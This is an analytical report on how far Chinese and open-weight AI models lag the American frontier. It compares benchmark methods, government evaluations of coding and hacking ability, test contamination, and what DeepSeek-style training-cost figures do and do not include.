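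CAISI's 460 points are also not comparable with Arena's 39. On both scales, a 400-point difference means a tenfold difference in odds, but Arena's are the odds of beating a rival in a vote and CAISI's are the odds of solving a task.

CAISI's statistical model is the simplest of its family, and it assumes that one number can describe an AI model's ability, even though ability varies by subject. V4 Pro came close to GPT-5.5 in mathematics and trailed it badly in hacking, so its score of 800 is a compromise between the two. That score depends on how much each subject counts, and CAISI weighted its five subjects equally. Its report on V4 Pro lists three mathematics tests and one hacking test, so the hacking test counted for about as much as all the mathematics tests together. Someone who cares mostly about mathematics would give it more weight and find a shorter lag. But CAISI committed to the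 tests before it saw the results, so it can't have picked them to make V4 Pro look bad.

### From a score to a date

Once every model has a score, converting the gap into months is simple in principle. CAISI looked for an American model that performed about as well as V4 Pro and found GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. V4 Pro came out eight and a half months later, and CAISI reported a lag of "about 8 months". It also fitted one straight line to the leading American models' scores over time and another to the Chinese models' scores, and the American line was roughly eight months ahead.

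Random error in the scores contributes little to the uncertainty. CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a margin of 28 points either way. If GPT-5 also scored near 800, the American frontier rose about 460 points between August and April, or 54 a month. At that rate, a 28-point error would change the estimated lag by about two weeks, while the choice between DeepSeek's tests and CAISI's changed it by six months.

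Matching models one by one has its own weakness. The frontier rises in steps, so a small difference in score can change the measured lag by months. In the table behind Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis, GPT-5 scores 150 points on Epoch's index. The next big step came on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.45. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, scores 149.94. Because it falls just short of GPT-5, a strict count starts at GPT-5's release and gives a lag of eight months. Kimi K2.6, released thirteen days after GLM-5.1, scores 151.6. It passes GPT-5 but not Gemini 3 Pro, so the count starts in November and gives a lag of five months.

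A difference of less than two points on the index shortened the lag by three months, and the margins of error on these scores are several points wide. A single model's lag is therefore unreliable if its score is close to a step. Trend lines like CAISI's smooth out the steps but assume that progress is steady. Epoch averages over many days and counts a follower as level when its score is close enough, but the estimated lag depends heavily on how close the score has to be.

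### Epoch AI's seven, three and four months

Epoch AI has published three averages that seem inconsistent. Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023, with a range of four to 14. Open models trailed closed ones by an average of about three months (3.5 before rounding) in an October 2025 analysis, and by four months in a May 2026 analysis. The seven-month average is about twice the October figure, even though the two kinds of gap overlap so much that the averages should be close.

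Part of the explanation is that Meta's Llama models kept the open-closed gap short in 2024 but did not shorten China's. Another part is how Epoch calculated the averages. For the countries, it averaged the lag on each day. No Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release, so that wait added many days with a large and growing lag to the average. The October analysis instead averaged the time open models took to reach each score level, so a long wait at one level counts only once.

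Epoch also used different rules for a tie. In the comparison of countries, a Chinese model had to come within one point of the American one. In October, an open model counted as having caught up unless its score was lower by a statistically significant amount, which is easier to satisfy when the margins of error are several points wide. In May, Epoch applied a similarly generous rule to each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It recalculated the scores on many random resamples of the test results and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. The lag was four months under that rule and six months when Epoch required the open model's score to be higher.

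The May gap of eight points suggests an even longer lag, because it is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The generous rule allows an open model to fall several points short, and at the pace of early 2026, gaining that many points took months. Epoch's estimate of four months and CAISI's of eight are therefore closer than they look. A stricter reader could justify an estimate of six months or more from Epoch's own data.

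The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models were falling behind. Epoch gave the October figure a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.3 months, which includes four, and it changed its method between the two estimates. The seven-month average for China is also out of date. Its data end around December 2025, when no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. In the May table, Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores about a point above o3.

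### Lag grows on every day without a release

Raschka gives Kimi K3.1 Pro a lag of 64 days on 4 November and 93 days on 3 December. The lag grew because the American model it had matched was 29 days older and no better open model had come out, not because Kimi K3.1 Pro got worse. A follower's lag grows by one day each day until its next strong release, when the lag drops at once.

EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that the model had reached the American level "within 93 days", but it took at most 64 days. The other 29 days passed after it had reached that level.

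Figures from release days show the follower's lag at its shortest. Raschka's fall from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but they leave out how the lag changed between releases. Moonshot had promised K3's weights by 27 July, 100 days before K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November. If Moonshot kept its promise and no other open model overtook K3, the lag grew from 95 days to about 195 before K3.1 Pro cut it to 64, and averaged about 145 days, or nearly five months, over that period. The lags reported at the two releases were about three months and two months.

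The assumption that nobody overtook K3 is plausible. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("After two quiet months for Chinese models, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?"; 佘, 2026) notes that Chinese developers had released only small, fast models since late July. American companies released several flagships in the same period.

The gap in points also moves up and down. According to 佘, Artificial Analysis expected the release of K3.1 Pro's weights to cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to three. EconoTimes reported that by 4 December K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in the index, so the numbers may not be strictly comparable, but most of November's gain seems to have disappeared after about a month.

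This makes release-day lags a poor basis for a trend. It is fair to compare one release day with another, and by that measure Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than R1. But comparing a release day with an average over all days, such as Epoch's, will make the gap seem to narrow even if it hasn't.

### A steady lag can mean a growing score gap

If the leader gains two points a month and the follower stays four months behind, the follower trails by eight points. If the leader speeds up to four points a month and the follower still reaches each level four months later, the gap grows to 16 points, even though the lag in months is unchanged. If the follower had instead held the gap at eight points, its lag would have shrunk to two months.

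The better measure depends on the purpose. Measuring the lag in months helps answer scaling01's question of how long one country will have a capability to itself. But a company choosing a model for next week's work needs to know how much better the leading model is today, and has little use for the age of the model that the cheap one has matched.

yaroslavvb makes a related distinction in the notes to the GLM-5.2 estimate. The 3.4 months describe how long ago a closed model had reached GLM-5.2's score of 51. They leave out the height of the frontier above it, and Claude Fable 5 already stood at 60.

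### Tests from each model's own era

All the estimates so far place models from different years on a common scale. Cloutier and colleagues think this is a mistake. People design a benchmark to separate current models, developers improve their models until it no longer separates them, and a new benchmark replaces it. A 2023 test is too easy to distinguish 2026 models, and a 2026 test is so hard that nearly all 2023 models would fail it. yaroslavvb ran into the second problem when the current Artificial Analysis index ranked Solar Mini, a small model, above stronger rivals from early 2024, so yaroslavvb had to remove it by hand.

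Cloutier and colleagues divided the history of language models into three eras and chose different tests for each. For early scaling, from 2022 to 2024, they used school mathematics, short programming problems and general-knowledge questions. For the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, they used competition mathematics and obscure doctoral-level questions. For the current agentic era, they used long software tasks, web research and customer service. Within each era, they set the best result on each test to 100, scaled the other models' scores against it and averaged the tests with equal weight. They ran most of the tests themselves.

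Cloutier and colleagues then measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era. In the first era, Llama 2 started 35.8 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo, and open models closed that gap only with Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024. In the second, DeepSeek-R1 started 12.1 points behind, and an updated R1 matched o1-preview in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview came out. In the third, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. They conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era.

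The best-supported part of this account is the cycle in which a closed developer finds a new method and jumps ahead, the others work out how it was done, and the gap closes until the next jump. Two other measures show the same turning point. In August 2024, the best open model was only seven points behind on Arena, and the gap on Epoch's index had vanished. OpenAI's reasoning models reopened the gap soon afterwards. A projection of that summer's trend would have put open models in the lead.

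The evidence that the lag halved is much weaker. Three eras allow only two comparisons, and the second depends on which model is taken to have opened the agentic era. Cloutier and colleagues chose Claude Opus 4.5 because experts found it the more reliable agent, but GPT-5.2 scored higher on their tests, and open models took six months to beat its score. If GPT-5.2 is used instead, the lag falls from eight and a half months to six, a drop of less than a third.

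Closed developers also release models more often than they used to. Cloutier and colleagues put the average interval between releases at 120 days in the reasoning era and 51 days in the agentic one. At those rates, closed developers released about two models while open developers were catching up with o1-preview, and nearly three while they were catching up with Opus 4.5. Open models now match a given American model sooner, but by then American developers have released at least as many newer models as before. Newer releases may be smaller improvements, so this doesn't prove that the gap has grown. But open models can catch up with a particular older model faster while their lag behind the current leader stays the same.

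Choosing tests by era still requires judgment, and Cloutier and colleagues admit they picked theirs partly by taste. Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their agentic tests, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better tools around it and partly because developers can train their models on exercises that closely resemble a public test.

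## Whether the lag is larger on tests developers have not seen

CAISI estimates that V4 Pro lags by eight months, four times the lag implied by DeepSeek's own results. CAISI's estimate rests partly on tests the public cannot see, and if their secrecy explains the difference, every lag calculated from public tests is too short. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Chinese models trail by more on most undisclosed tests, but they also trail badly on some public ones, and Kimi K3 came close to the top of at least one private test.

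### How a public test can hide a gap

Developers train models on text from the web, and the questions in public tests are on the web, often next to their answers. If a question was in the training text, the model may reproduce the answer without being able to solve a similar problem. Researchers call this contamination. It can happen by accident, though careful developers search their data for known test questions and remove them.

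A developer can tune a model to a test even if the test questions haven't leaked. If the developer knows that customers look at a particular coding test, it can write thousands of similar practice tasks and reward the model for solving them. The model gets better at such tasks, but its score rises more than its ability at other programming improves.

A test can hide a gap between models if they all score near the maximum, even when every developer has behaved properly. PUMaC 2024, one of CAISI's mathematics tests, has 55 problems from a secondary-school competition. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96.4%, equivalent to 53 right answers. Each could improve by only two problems, so the tie is weak evidence about how they compare on harder mathematics.

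Contamination and tuning distort the gap between countries only if one side gains more from them. American companies also train on the web and want high scores. Chinese developers may have more to gain, because a company little known abroad needs good published results to attract users, while OpenAI and Anthropic can learn from the work of their many business customers. This explanation is a guess about motives, and CAISI's results can be explained without it.

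### CAISI's results, test by test

Two of the nine tests CAISI gave V4 Pro were held out, meaning that their questions are not public. One is PortBench, which CAISI wrote. The model has to rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language, and hidden checks measure how much of the new version works. The other is the "semi-private" set of ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test from the ARC Prize Foundation. A limited number of outside companies may have seen its questions.

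The table shows percentage scores from CAISI's report on V4 Pro and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). GPT-5.4 mini is a small, cheap OpenAI model that CAISI included for comparison.

| Test | Public? | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (school mathematics) | Yes | 96 | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | Yes | 90 | 91 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
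| FrontierScience (olympiad science) | Yes | 74 | 75 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | Yes | 74 | 75 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 32 | 39 | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench (rewriting software) | No | 44 | 42 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Partly | 46 | – | – | 63 | 79 |

According to DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6. On each of CAISI's tests of school mathematics and science, V4 Pro likewise scores higher than Opus 4.6 or within a point of it. But it trails Opus 4.6 by 16 points on PortBench and by 17 on ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek's figures could still be accurate, because it chose tests on which its model was close to the American ones, and CAISI used others.

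GLM-5.2's results follow the same split. Z.ai placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it scored 41.7% on PortBench, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 80.1% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview. In mathematics, it scored slightly below Mythos Preview on two tests and slightly above it on the third. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at its release, yet the model did no better on PortBench than V4 Pro had.

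The larger lag on PortBench may not be specific to Chinese models, since OpenAI's small model, GPT-5.4 mini, shows the same pattern. It trails GPT-5.5 by eight points on the public software test and 37 on PortBench, while V4 Pro trails by seven and 34. So the public test makes a weak American model look close to the frontier too. OpenAI may also tune its small models to public tests, but these software results don't suggest that DeepSeek tuned V4 Pro more than OpenAI tuned GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro clearly outperforms GPT-5.4 mini only in mathematics, by three to seven points.

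Mythos Preview scored 90% on SWE-Bench Verified, nine points above GPT-5.5, so the test is not saturated in the way PUMaC is. The two software tests also involve different work. On SWE-Bench Verified, a model fixes reported faults from twelve well-known code projects one at a time, while on PortBench it has to produce a whole program. A model can be good at small repairs but do badly on a larger job, and it would then score low on PortBench whether or not the questions had been published.

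The hacking puzzles support the same conclusion. CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, yet V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 39 points on it, more than on either held-out test, though CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from part of the test. A public test can show a large gap if it is hard enough and developers haven't focused on it.

### Public and private tests across several years

Nine tests of one model aren't enough to tell whether a larger lag arises because the tests are private or because they are harder. A 2026 analysis was designed to separate these explanations, using 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public, with results going back to 2023. For each benchmark, the analysis used a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed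 several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed them on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months for each.

By this measure, the best open models were eight to ten months behind on the private benchmarks and four to six months behind on the public ones. The lag was shortest around the release of R1 and had grown since on both kinds of test. The recent results were nearly the same for Chinese open models alone.

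These estimates rest on about 110 observations, or six or seven per benchmark over more than three years, so only a few are recent enough to reflect the current lag. Choosing the observations also took judgment, because many benchmarks had no results for some important models and someone had to decide whether an untested model would have crossed a threshold first. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of those decisions, and the human analysts overruled it in some cases, always to include more data.

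Four of the eight private tests come from two families, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI, and American companies may have seen some of the questions in both. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath problems, and testers have sent ARC-AGI questions through closed-model developers' services. If that helped American models, they crossed the thresholds earlier than they otherwise would have, and the measured lag is too long. Open models may also have scored too low, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, some of which run them badly.

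The private tests also measure different things from the public ones. All three benchmarks in the analysis's "reasoning" category were private, so their long lags might come from the subject rather than the secrecy. In a cleaner experiment, researchers would write one set of questions, publish half, keep the rest secret and compare the same models on both halves a year later. None of the 17 benchmarks was split this way. The longer lag on private tests is still worth taking seriously because it fits CAISI's results for V4 Pro, but the claim that it is twice as long is much less secure.

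### Kimi K3: close to the top at office work

Kimi K3 makes the comparison harder because its best and worst results don't divide neatly into public and private tests. Moonshot published results for 35 tests when it launched the model in July 2026. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot did not claim that K3 was better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship, though those numbers alone might suggest it.

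Moonshot's 35 tests focused on vision and agentic work, in which a model uses software tools over many steps, with twelve tests of each. Eight others covered coding and only three covered reasoning and knowledge. scaling01 pointed out that Moonshot had included no tests of hacking, biology, chemistry or very long documents, and no serious mathematics. In a preliminary result from Epoch AI on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, K3 came out behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Anyone judging by the near-perfect scores of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 in school mathematics would have expected a newer and larger Chinese model to do much better.

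K3 did better on independent tests of office work. Artificial Analysis (2026), which also ranked K3 third on its general index, gave it 1,668 points on GDPval-AA, a rating of models on professional tasks, compared with 1,600 for Opus 4.8 and 1,760 for Fable 5. Under the usual formula for such ratings, graders would prefer Fable 5's work to K3's about 63% of the time. K3 came first on a test of automating tasks across business software, with 53%.

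The most important result here is from AA-Briefcase, a private test of long knowledge-work assignments. K3 came second to Fable 5 and scored 732 points above the earlier Kimi K2.6. Moonshot could not have trained on the assignments unless they had leaked. If Chinese scores depended mainly on familiarity with the questions, K3 should have ranked lower on this test than on the general index, but it ranked higher. Moonshot could still have trained K3 on many similar office tasks, since only the test's questions are private.

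Some close observers still expected K3 to be weaker in use than in tests. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated that the model was at least four months behind, with six as the best guess, and thought its benchmark results probably overstated its ability. One reason was that K3's published scores all came from its highest effort setting, where it typically used many more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in similar tests. As Dubach noted, Moonshot conceded in its launch post that K3 was less pleasant to use than those two models.

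### Kimi K3: far behind at hacking

A week after the launch, UK AISI and CAISI published their joint results. One of the two tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It has 41 tasks based on known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser, and gives partial credit for each stage a model reaches. K3 scored 32%. The leading American models, which the institutes did not name, averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 did not reach the most serious outcome in any task, while the leading models reached it in an average of 20.

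K3 also trailed Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench, although it had beaten that model on 30 of Moonshot's 35 tests. Opus 4.8 scored 38% when CAISI tested it earlier in July. That run and the later one may not be fully comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% in the first and 24% in the second. If the second run tended to produce slightly higher scores, the real gap between K3 and Opus 4.8 was larger than the difference in their scores.

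The other test was the simulated company network on which K3 averaged 17 of 32 steps and GLM-5.2 averaged 11, against 28.5 for the best American models. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need around twenty hours for the whole attack. K3's results varied between attempts, and it completed the whole attack in one of its ten. Only four publicly released closed models had done that before, and the best of those succeeded six or seven times in ten.

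ExploitBench is public, so secrecy can't explain K3's poor result on it. Moonshot may have trained K3 less for this kind of work, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raised the possibility that distillation was responsible. K3 was also being compared in July with American models that had recently improved sharply. UK AISI counted the gains made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April among the largest it had ever seen in hacking.

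### UK AISI's hacking tests from 2025 to December 2026

UK AISI has the best series for judging whether the lag is changing on tests that it controls. It published its first estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), after giving models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The tasks ranged from some that a technically minded novice could do to eight that would usually need a specialist with more than ten years' experience. UK AISI also ran the models on simulated networks to test whether they could sustain a long operation.

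On UK AISI's unpublished tests, open models released between January and September 2025 lagged by six to ten months. The newer estimate of four to seven months comes from GLM-5.2, which was four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven on a simulated network. Its lag on the short tasks was the same at every level of difficulty. V4 Pro was five months behind on those tasks.

V4 Pro's result on the network is hard to reconcile with that range. It did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier in hacking even when new, so on that one test V4 Pro was more than seven months behind. Much of the case for a shorter lag rests on GLM-5.2. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stops because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses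 track of a long plan.

The lag in months narrowed while the gap in scores widened. In June, GLM-5.2 reached the level American models had reached in February, but by then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had set higher scores. UK AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat those gains.

On 8 December 2026, Britain's AISI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, which compared K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model from June 2026, on three new simulated networks with stronger security than before. On the first, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close but did not finish. Neither completed the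 hardest network, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both completed.

Three successes against two in ten attempts is no evidence that K3.1 Pro is better, and with so few runs even "comparable" is only a rough description. But the networks were new, so Moonshot is unlikely to have prepared K3.1 Pro for them. K3.1 Pro reached the level of Mythos 5 about four months after Mythos 5 appeared. UK AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held", but these results make it hard to argue that the true lag on unfamiliar hacking tests is always eight months or more.

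K3.1 Pro looks closer to OpenAI's model on general tests. Willison reported that Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro 55 points at launch and GPT-6 Astra 53. Moonshot AI claimed a bigger lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, with 65.7% against 58.2%. Yet of the two, only GPT-6 Astra completed the hardest British network. Moonshot also reported that K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on the company's own long coding test, up from 56% for K3. Only Moonshot has access to that test, so it has none of the advantages of a test the developer has not seen.

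### Objections to the official tests

A weakness of undisclosed tests is that outsiders cannot check them. CAISI has published only a short description of PortBench, so they cannot tell whether its instructions are clear, its hidden checks are fair, or its choice of programming languages happens to suit American models. GLM-5.2's score also has a wide margin of error, 4.5 points either way, but this is far too small to explain its 38-point deficit to Mythos Preview.

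The best check is whether different testers agree. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about equal to Opus 4.6 in hacking, and UK AISI reached the same result on its own short tasks. Anyone with the money can rerun ExploitBench. PortBench has no such support, so the estimated gap in software engineering depends heavily on one test from one agency.

Held-out tests may also be less secret from American developers than from Chinese ones. CAISI can keep its questions away from Chinese developers, but it has to send them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, where those companies could see them. There is no sign that any American company has trained on PortBench, and the risk is probably small for a new test, but it will grow as CAISI reuses the test on later American models.

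CAISI is part of the department that runs America's chip controls, so its possible bias matters. But its methods suggest that it tried to test the Chinese models fairly. It chose its tests in advance, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it was running V4 Pro correctly. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommended, without which the scores were 5% to 10% lower.

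A choice of tests can be biased even when it is made in advance, and CAISI's presentation was less even-handed than its method. To explain why its estimate differed from DeepSeek's, CAISI listed the tests DeepSeek had reported alongside its own tests on which V4 Pro lagged, but left out those on which V4 Pro did well. This omission affects readers' impression but not the eight-month estimate, which used the full set of tests.

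CAISI also changed its set of tests between the two reports. In July it dropped ARC-AGI-2, its only test of abstract reasoning, and added ExploitBench. It then judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months, down from eight in the report less than two months earlier. Some of this apparent improvement may come from the change of tests, because V4 Pro had done poorly on ARC-AGI-2.

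The estimated lag depends partly on how much weight a test gives each subject. CAISI weighted its subjects equally, so hacking made up a fifth of V4 Pro's result, although most customers never ask a model to attack anything. By scaling01's count, the Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agentic work and short coding problems, where Moonshot has done well. scaling01 estimated K3's lag at 1.2 to 1.6 months from that index, and at 4.4 to 5.3 months from a provisional score on Epoch AI's broader one. A business buying help with reports has good reason to prefer the first estimate, while a government worried about the whole range of AI abilities has good reason to prefer the second.

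CAISI and UK AISI tested the American models with some protections switched off, namely the filters that block dangerous requests. Ordinary customers can't switch these off, so the scores overstate what most people can get from the models. The scores do show what the models are able to do, which is the right measure for comparing the two countries' technology. A criminal or a security researcher choosing a tool might reasonably reach a different conclusion, because K3 attempted the hacking tasks without its safeguards stopping it. The filters have little bearing on PortBench, where the work is harmless, and the American lead there is just as large.

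The tests may also underestimate what Chinese models can do. CAISI runs every model with the same simple agent software and a fixed token budget, which is fair in one sense but disadvantages models that need many tokens. UK AISI acknowledged that it had probably underestimated open models slightly because it made no special effort to tune its set-up for them. American models might also have gained from such tuning, so it is unclear how much it would narrow the gap.

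K3's hacking results deserve less weight in a judgment about Chinese AI as a whole than they got in the headlines. The two institutes called their assessment preliminary, and Chinese models don't always lag furthest in hacking. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall.

K3.1 Pro's results are even harder to interpret because, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot deliberately weakened the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing it. K3.1 Pro still matched Mythos 5. Moonshot may have a stronger unreleased version, in which case the British tests understate how close the company has come. Alternatively, the weakening may have had little effect on attacks against a whole network. Only Moonshot could find out, by running the original model on the same networks.

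## What training cost and price show

A Chinese model that trails the American frontier by months could still be a sign of convergence if it cost far less to build. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) makes this argument using DeepSeek-R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of under $6 million. In April 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had projected that a frontier training run would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. Grogan concludes that R1 cost about a thousandth of that projection, and that the leading developers' account of their costs was wrong. But the $6 million covers only the computing for one successful model at o1's level, while Amodei was forecasting the cost of more capable models that nobody had yet trained.

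### Where $5.6 million and $294,000 come from

DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3, a general model it released in December 2024. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules. Each trillion tokens of text took about 180,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), so the full 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million. Later stages brought the total to 2.788 million, the figure that *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) gives in its table of training costs. DeepSeek then assumed that each hour cost $2 to rent:

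2.788 million GPU-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

The $5.6 million for V3's training run is a notional rent. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, say that DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so it probably never paid anyone that amount. The rate of $2 an hour per chip is still reasonable. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026), which estimates the cost of a month of biology research by AI agents, uses the same rate and puts it close to the 2026 median for the chips that research used. V3's run would have cost $4.2 million at $1.50 an hour and $8.4 million at $3.

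Two outside checks suggest that DeepSeek didn't understate the GPU-hours, though some people suspected it had. Epoch AI used a rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token to estimate that V3, with 37 billion active parameters, needed about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Given the reported hours, DeepSeek's chips ran at only 23% of their top speed, so if anything the run took a lot of GPU time for a model of this design. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas for the computing a model needs, which predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours.

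DeepSeek published the cost of training R1 later in 2025, in a revised version of its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company ran 512 H800s for about 198 hours to make R1-Zero, an experimental model, and for about 80 hours to make R1. Creating training examples took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total was 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 each. This covers only turning V3 into a reasoning model. The base model cost roughly $6 million more, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

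The disclosed cost was less than a third of the roughly $1 million that Epoch AI had estimated for this stage. The disclosure also counts against Patel and colleagues' suspicion that DeepSeek had withheld the figure because it would reveal more chips than the company admitted to having. The run used 512 chips for less than two weeks, a small job even for the cluster DeepSeek had already described.

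### What the two figures leave out

DeepSeek's V3 report says the cost excludes earlier research and trial runs. The Interconnects newsletter article *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* reports that the team behind Tülu 3, an American open model, fine-tuned about 1,000 models before it was happy with its method. A final-run figure would count only one of them. The article estimates that DeepSeek's experiments for V3 took two to four times the computing of the final run, or $11 million to $22 million at the same rental price. R1's figure also omits DeepSeek's first tests of its method, which used older chips and a model with 30 billion parameters. DeepSeek gave no cost for that work.

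*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) provides a second way to estimate the missing part. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research computing bills when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated what the companies' released models cost to train and compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

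| Company | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

If V3's final run made up a similar share of its total computing, all the computing for V3 cost between $25 million and $58 million. That is more than Interconnects' estimate implies, but both estimates are in the tens of millions of dollars. Neither includes salaries. The V3 paper lists 139 technical authors, and Patel and colleagues report that DeepSeek allegedly offered promising candidates over $1.3 million.

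Estimates of DeepSeek's spending as a whole are much larger than the $5.6 million reported for V3. Interconnects put a year of the company's operations at around $500 million. Patel and colleagues estimated that its servers had cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate. These sums don't show that DeepSeek misreported V3's cost, because the company also used its servers for other models and for customers, and shared them with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it came from. A fair comparison would set the company-wide sums against an American company's annual budget and the $5.6 million against the cost of an American training run.

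### Costs of the 2026 models

Outsiders know less about the training costs of newer models. A figure of $4.6 million circulated widely for Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, said it was "not an official number" and that the cost was hard to quantify because so much of it was research and experiments (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*).

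No developer of a 2026 flagship, Chinese or American, seems to have published a training cost figure like V3's. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters and, according to The Decoder, was trained on 33 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, that comes to about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as for V3. If DeepSeek's chips were no more efficient than they were for V3, the main run cost around $16 million at $2 per chip-hour. This rough estimate leaves out everything after the first stage of training, which may have added substantially to the cost.

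Moonshot disclosed neither the training data nor the number of active parameters when it launched Kimi K3, so the same estimate would be guesswork. For K3.1 Pro, it would also miss the much larger second stage of training that distinguishes that model from K3. The best recent American figure is for gpt-oss, an open model that OpenAI trained in 2025. Training took 2.1 million GPU-hours on H100 chips, which comes to $4.2 million at $2 an hour. An American company could therefore also keep the cost of the final training run low when it trained a small enough model.

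### Why a follower pays less

The computing needed to reach any fixed level of ability gets cheaper over time, as researchers find better methods and chips improve. If the cost falls by a factor *k* each year, a company that reaches the level *m* months after the leader pays this fraction of the original cost:

k^(−m/12)

At *k* = 3, a company eight months behind pays 3^(−8/12), or about 48%, of what the leader paid. At *k* = 10, it pays about 22%. The table gives the fraction for other values, including the four-month lag in Epoch AI's general estimate.

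| Yearly fall in cost (*k*) | 4 months behind | 8 months behind | 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.68 | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| 3 | 69% | 48% | 33% |
| 4 | 63% | 40% | 25% |
| 10 | 46% | 22% | 10% |

The evidence for *k* is thin for such an important number. The lowest value comes from a 2020 paper by Amodei's team, then at OpenAI, and covers only gains from better algorithms. In January 2025 Amodei guessed that the yearly rate had risen to about four. Patel and colleagues also gave four as the usual estimate and credited Amodei with arguing for ten, but Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* gives ten as the size of a rare single innovation, not a yearly rate. Four is therefore the best-supported value, three is easy to defend, and ten would need much better evidence. None of these values was measured on 2026 models.

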